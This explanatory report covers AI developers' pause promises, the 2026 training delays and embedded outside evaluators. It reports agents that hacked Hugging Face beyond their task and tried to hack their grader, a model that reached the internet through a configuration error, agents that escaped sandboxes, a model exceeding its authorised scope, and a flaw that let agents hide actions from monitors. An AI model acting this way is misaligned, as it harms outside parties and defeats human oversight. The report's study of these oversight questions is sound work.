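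The other premise, that a developer that pauses loses its influence, depends on how long the pause lasts. In its 2023 plan, Anthropic assumed it could keep serving customers and working on safety during a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early statement on the policy, the company expected to use its best existing models to develop safeguards for the next ones. A two-month pause would probably leave most of that intact. Karnofsky was worried about a much longer one. He saw no way to protect models from the most capable state hackers in the time available without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down to a similar degree. After several years, Anthropic's researchers would be studying badly outdated models, and governments would probably give less weight to its views.

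Even if both premises are true, pausing would raise the total risk only if Anthropic's research and influence at the frontier reduce the risk from other developers' models by more than its own new models add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its new models add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If its work reduces the risk from other models by 3 points, pausing would raise the total by 1 point, but if it reduces that risk by only 1 point, pausing would lower the total by 1. Both figures are hard to estimate, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to overestimate its own good influence. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause.

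### How binding the promise was

Critics object that Anthropic must have foreseen competition in 2023. The first policy supports them, since in its footnote about rivals' models Anthropic described the race to the bottom and refused to take part in it. Anthropic answers that other things did not go as it had hoped. It had expected dangerous abilities to be easy to recognise, so that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it was hard to argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that it was high. By the time researchers finished a laboratory trial, more powerful models were available. Governments also became more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

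That explains why the promise became harder to keep, but not why Anthropic didn't make it conditional from the start. METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, had suggested in 2023 that developers include an escape clause in case others rushed ahead. A developer that used the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic added a broad escape clause only in the second version of its policy. From then on the promise was conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund note, but the company did not correct the widespread impression that it was binding.

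Anthropic helped to create that impression. In its early statement, it described the policy as protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. One critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. Others say people chose jobs partly because of the promise. These claims rest on memory rather than records, and Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression and wishes the first version had not given it so strongly.

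Karnofsky's main defence is that these policies were never chiefly meant to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals do this best. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took the cooperation of many teams with other priorities. The requirements for higher levels had the opposite effect because nobody could meet them in time. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced the company to stop, so staff had a reason to argue that the model hadn't crossed it.

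This point is serious because a promise that discourages honest assessment can make a company less safe. It also casts doubt on the promise's value as a signal. If Anthropic's leaders would have changed the policy as soon as it required a pause they disagreed with, outsiders were relying on those leaders' judgement all along. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this, and he thinks it is better to admit that.

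Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third, but still expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will cause less alarm than breaking the promise would have.

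Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, say 60 days, instead of an unlimited one, after a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. That would have limited how far it fell behind while giving governments and competitors a visible warning. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals. These would slow Anthropic far less than a long pause, so the risk of falling behind is a weak reason to leave them out.

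The Future of Life Institute found that other leading developers have also retreated from promises to pause unilaterally. When pledges depend on what competitors do, one careless developer can release all the others from theirs. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes its own reasoning, it should campaign harder for regulation, since a law could require every developer to stop at the same point. Anthropic agrees that it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

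## The training and release delays of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, though it could still pause whenever it thought it should. Nine months later it announced that it had postponed training its next model. By then OpenAI had twice paused parts of its training and shelved a model it had planned to release. Most of these delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume, but they give some idea of what developers will give up for safety in practice.

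### The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's delays

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

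OpenAI announced its first delay on 18 August. It had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

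Anthropic, Google and Meta admitted that their models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable, and he thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent another incident.

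OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

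OpenAI published its account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. A competitor that had slowed down in response to the pause could have kept waiting for those three weeks while OpenAI was already training, unless it learned of the restart another way. Such a reporting delay would make a conditional commitment hard to maintain, because each company needs to know whether the others are still complying.

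It is also unclear how much safer the restart was. OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitoring. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

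OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, delayed a product rather than a training run. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Shelving a nearly finished model probably costs more per week than postponing one that does not exist yet, because the developer has already paid for most of the training and is giving up sales.

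### The argument for slowing down

Employees had asked for a coordinated slowdown before either company announced a delay. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them thought signing could harm them.

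According to the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, critics called the letter naive about China and said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. But a company can consistently want everyone to slow down and be unwilling to slow down alone, as in the earlier two-company example. The second criticism does apply to a short delay, which a company can bear without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

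In his September essay, Amodei explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can do both, so studying them is useful. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

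His two reasons for urgency are the Hugging Face incident and *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. He says recursive self-improvement has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. He uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, not halting training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first, since the others depend on other companies or governments.

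### What Anthropic postponed

Amodei had already asked for a slowdown when, on 30 November, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

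Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think at least some of the claims are exaggerated or mistaken.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software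 with its own. Before using an important new training method, it now assesses whether the method is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting model.

Separately, Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that the delay affects only some new frontier models, though other reports describe it as a pause on all of them. The narrower description fits better with Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the announcement, which says that Anthropic released updated versions of its leading models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

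The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 90 days. If each model must wait 14 days, it could help with research on its successor for the remaining 76, and the previous model could be used during the wait, whereas a 90-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to study a new model before it affects the next one, but would slow research only a little.

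Safety research is exempt from the wait and can begin as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between safety work and capability work. This is a real problem because much research is both. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is better aligned, but also more useful to a programmer who wants it to write the next training system.

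*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers can still use the current Claude models during the delay. Smaller-scale internal research also continues. Amodei says this will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

### What the delays cost

Amodei wrote that holding back models from internal use and from release had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. Neither he nor OpenAI, which called its September pause a competitive disadvantage, has given enough information to reliably estimate the cost of a delay. But the size of Anthropic's delay can be judged against Amodei's claim that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of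 a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a complete six-week halt would lose as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have in late 2025. The real loss is smaller because other research continues and the company can use the chips for other work.

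Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. That delay was more than twice as long as the one in November and applied to a model that already existed, so it was probably a bigger sacrifice, though it attracted less attention at the time of Amodei's post.

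Anthropic's shares rose after the November announcement. The company had listed them on 19 November in the largest offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to about $1.3 trillion. On the day of the essay, the shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, which added nearly $200 billion to the company's value.

That rise is poor evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged many funds to buy them. Investors could also have learned of the delay earlier from Anthropic's prospectus. The 26 October filing reportedly said that the company had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative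 to competitors and reduce its revenue. If investors had already taken this into account, the share price in late November could not show how much they thought the delay would cost.

Competitors kept releasing models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. These releases probably took some business from OpenAI while it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The cost of Anthropic's delay isn't yet measurable, because a model that starts pretraining in November would not have been ready to compete with these releases anyway. Anthropic will bear that cost later in 2027 if a rival releases a better model during the weeks when Anthropic's would otherwise have been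 on sale.

### Triggers, lengths and checks

The delays differ most in what set them off and in how much outsiders can observe.

| Delay | Trigger | Length | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Little beyond OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run | The same | Until 28 August | Little beyond OpenAI's statements |
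| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A research model gains internet access | 11 days | OpenAI's account, published 22 days after the restart |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeds its authority in tests | No end date given | Whether the model goes on sale |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Little, though the prospectus mentions a delay |
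| Anthropic holds back some general releases | Misuse detection is not good enough | Until detection improves | Whether the models go on sale |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model for capability research | Each model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Little without access to internal records |

In every case the developer decides when the delay ends. OpenAI paused training after incidents and resumed once it was satisfied with its repairs. A company might do this for purely commercial reasons, since another break-in could bring lawsuits and angry customers. Anthropic's delay is more unusual because, by the company's account, nothing had gone wrong.

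That account is hard to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. A training run can be delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or faulty data, and a company could describe the delay as a safety measure. The stock market listing makes the account slightly more credible because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. An outside evaluator working inside the company could confirm the dates and the reasons if Anthropic gave it the right records.

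### How other developers responded

OpenAI answered within hours with a proposal by Altman and Brockman to require sufficient safeguards before each new level of capability. The proposal applies to future models, and UA.News's account of the reply mentions no matching delay. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity, the proposed measure of a model's ability, in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

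Google responded mainly by carrying on. In September Logan Kilpatrick, a manager there, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported the September essay. After reports that Claude had solved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, publicly opposed handing society over to AI. None of the three committed his company to waiting in these statements.

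Amodei expects good practices to spread through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy them because employees and customers want them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may cite a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

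His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages others to go faster too. Amodei acknowledges the tension. He says the method works best for the leading company but still works for others, which weakens the case against a delay that might end Anthropic's lead.

### How much restraint this was

Anthropic's delay is encouraging for people who hope that developers can restrain themselves. Under the company's current policy, its promises to delay depend largely on what competitors do, and nothing in those conditions clearly required it to wait in November. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. This time it waited while Google was releasing new models, which is more than an outsider would have expected from its written commitments.

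The delay does not test Anthropic's argument against pausing when other developers don't, because that argument is about pauses long enough to make a company lose its influence. Anthropic can consistently believe a short delay is worth the expense and a long one would be a mistake.

By Amodei's standard, the six-week delay was small. He thinks an extra year or two, roughly nine to seventeen times as long, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, thinks even two years would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince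 China that America was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was impossible. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. The promise is as broad as the one Anthropic withdrew in February, but it has no tests or thresholds, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

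The transfer of staff is better evidence of restraint than the six-week delay. A careless developer could announce a delay to a run that was already late and lose nothing, but moving senior people off the teams that build its models would slow its progress. More than 100 people would provide over 600 person-weeks of work during the delay, but more than 5,000 if they stayed in their new posts for a year, and Nolan reports that the earlier transfers, at least, were indefinite. Outsiders could find out whether those employees stayed more easily than when a training run began, because people talk about their jobs and change employers.

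Some critics think the delay is mainly a way to obtain favourable laws, since Amodei announced it in an essay that proposes legislation. They call this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a company that makes AI video software, argues that rules for frontier developers would favour companies that can afford large legal teams and would keep newcomers out.

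This criticism is plausible for rules that demand expensive audits, since a new company would have to pay for them before it had much revenue. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which applies only after a significantly more powerful model, and so delays whichever company is ahead and gives the others time to catch up. The economist Alex Tabarrok also disputes the criticism, according to UA.News. He says that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

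A developer that sincerely believed delays were necessary would also want a law requiring them, because waiting would put it at less of a disadvantage if its competitors had to wait too. A developer that only wanted to handicap its competitors would say the same things in public. If Congress did nothing, the two would behave differently, because only the sincere developer would have a reason to keep waiting.

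Public pressure is another possible motive. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. These events may help explain the timing of Amodei's essay, but if Tech Trenches describes the prospectus accurately, Anthropic had decided on the delay at least three weeks before either event.

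January will be a better test of Anthropic's willingness to delay for safety. The company told investors to expect a delay of more than a month, so six weeks is close to what they had reason to assume when they bought the shares. If Anthropic waited until March because its safeguards were still inadequate, it would have to explain to new shareholders why it was letting competitors get further ahead.

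## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outsiders could verify little about the delays of 2026 because the evidence was in the developers' own records. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff, could read those records and question the people who wrote them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Both had signed agreements by mid-November, but on very different terms.

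### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside organisations have tested AI models for years, usually just before release and in a hurry. WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, though OpenAI had agreed to five. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

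Giving outside evaluators more time to test a finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing is not enough. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its public release, for example by tampering with its successor. Second, the danger also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. Third, a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

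Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the break-in at Hugging Face supports the conclusion, because examining the finished product would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic made its promise on 12 September, in Amodei's first essay on pacing. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. He spoke of "employee-like access" to the company's systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

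Within days Anthropic announced its first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. WAMC points out that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Each company has committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. An evaluator with that much business at stake risks losing it by writing a harsh report.

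On 29 September President Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (another name for Elon Musk's xAI) had signed. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary. Its wording is also much looser than Altman's, because a consultant who spent a week reading a company's documents would arguably satisfy it.

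### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

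Outside evaluators at Anthropic do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. But it generally tries to share these details, after an internal review, when an assessment depends on them.

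METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories they agreed on beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Anthropic had to be persuaded to offer these terms. Reuters reported (via CNA) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about any redactions and limits on access.

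METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. An evaluator that needs permission to publish can still help Anthropic find mistakes, but its published findings are weaker evidence because readers don't know what the company held back.

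### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to test:

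1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR has also provisionally agreed to assess how OpenAI monitors its models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

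Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement gives the public little independent evidence.

Apollo's access has tight limits. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this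 limits its conclusions.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions, and it calls this right an essential part of the pilot.

### How the terms compare

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo each cover six people, which makes them the easiest to compare.

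| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment staff, with three categories excluded | Code, data, training records and models relevant to the agreed claims |
| Choice of questions | Can report on risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims, for specified models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff can talk to the team as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
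| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Disputes over redactions | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

The difference in how freely METR and Apollo can talk to staff may matter most. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend and nobody recorded it. At Anthropic, she could mention this to someone from METR over lunch. At OpenAI, unless she was on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before hearing the details. She might reasonably decide to say nothing, and Apollo would then not know what to look for in the records.

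OpenAI's terms look better on technical access. Apollo can test copies of a model saved at different stages of training and compare them with the rewards the model received. This could show when a bad behavior began, which an evaluator couldn't learn from documents and meetings alone.

Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an outside evaluator. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. According to Tom's Hardware, donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies fund its work. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, and it needs access to unreleased ones. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

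### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Many safety researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She says these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

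Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he knows from experience what such evaluators need.

OpenAI answers that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have heard informally.

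The industry has no agreed standard, and starting with narrow questions is a sensible way to learn. A team with four claims to test is also more likely to reach a definite answer than one that could look at anything. But Altman set a standard himself when he promised access like an employee's, and few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI also had an example to work from, since Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier.

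Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the Accord but not the pledge, and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the pledge. If OpenAI does treat the Accord as its standard, the industry's weaker promise will have made it easier for OpenAI to back away from Altman's stronger one.

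### How much six people can examine

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He was talking about METR's team at Anthropic, but Apollo's team is the same size. Krell expects evaluators with an employee's access to have as much to read as an employee does, and to spend most of their time keeping up with it while they try to design their own tests. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

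Suppose a company has 200 training environments, five of which have a serious flaw. If outside evaluators have time to examine 20, chosen at random, they have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. If an employee tells the evaluators where to look, they could find a flaw on the first day.

A small team can therefore be useful if it chooses its own questions and staff can speak to it freely. Even then, it is better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. In the example, a team that picked environments at random would miss every flawed one 59% of the time, so a report of no problems should reassure readers only slightly.

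### What evaluators cost a company

AI companies fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNA. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator could easily remember a useful training method. To reduce this risk, Anthropic has binding agreements with the six METR staff, who can't share what they see even with METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a small group within METR may see.

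These precautions do not help when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Knowing how much computing power a training run used, for example, could help a competitor estimate the run's cost and help the public judge how much more capable the model might be. CNA reports that such overlaps have led to disputes and redactions.

Staff time is probably a smaller expense. If six evaluators each took up ten hours of employees' time a week, that would equal one and a half full-time jobs. Anthropic has moved far more people than that to safety work. The expense would be greater if the evaluators kept taking their questions to the few engineers who understood a training run while those engineers were trying to finish it.

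How much unfavourable findings harm a company depends on what the evaluators see. An outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research has already increased concern about recursive self-improvement. A published evaluation could also give more evidence to plaintiffs such as the state of California, which sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. However, an earlier pilot at OpenAI found faults that the company says it has fixed.

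Admitting outside evaluators can be a costly signal that an AI company is careful. The signal is strongest when evaluators can choose what to examine and publish what they find. Limiting them to a few questions makes the signal much less costly, so it reveals less about how careful the company is.

Ending the arrangement would also be harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI. If Anthropic took away METR's access, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass a company that has promoted the arrangement so heavily. Apollo's pilot ends after four months, so OpenAI could decline to renew it without breaking the agreement.

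### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place resident examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest difference is who appoints the examiners. In the United States, a government agency assigns bank examiners, and a bank that expects a bad report cannot turn them away. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries experts who spoke to Reuters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told WAMC that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He thinks only a legal requirement would change this.

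Payment is only a partial guide to an evaluator's independence. American national banks pay the fees that fund their main supervisor, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so on payment alone it is more independent than a bank examiner. But Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR could not do the same work without it.

Bank examiners also have the legal power to demand a bank's records, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. METR can ask for documents, but if it found that a training run was dangerous, Anthropic could still continue the run. Legal power does not guarantee good supervision. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though its supervisors had already identified serious weaknesses.

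METR's right to publish partly makes up for its lack of power. Bank examiners normally keep their reports confidential, and nuclear power's peer inspectors do the same with their grades, but both can rely on a regulator to act on a serious problem. METR has no such regulator, so it puts pressure on companies mainly through public criticism. Redactions are therefore much more damaging than they would be in banking.

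A financial auditor may be a closer comparison, since a company normally chooses its auditor too. Tom's Hardware mentions critics who draw this parallel because accounting has a history of conflicts of interest, and who want government regulation instead. The comparison fits Accenture better than it fits METR, because Accenture has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic.

### Google, Meta and xAI

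By signing the Accord, Google, Meta and xAI also promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but none of them joined Altman's September pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's. METR, an outside evaluator, has carried out pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI has given METR free use of its models for evaluations and research.

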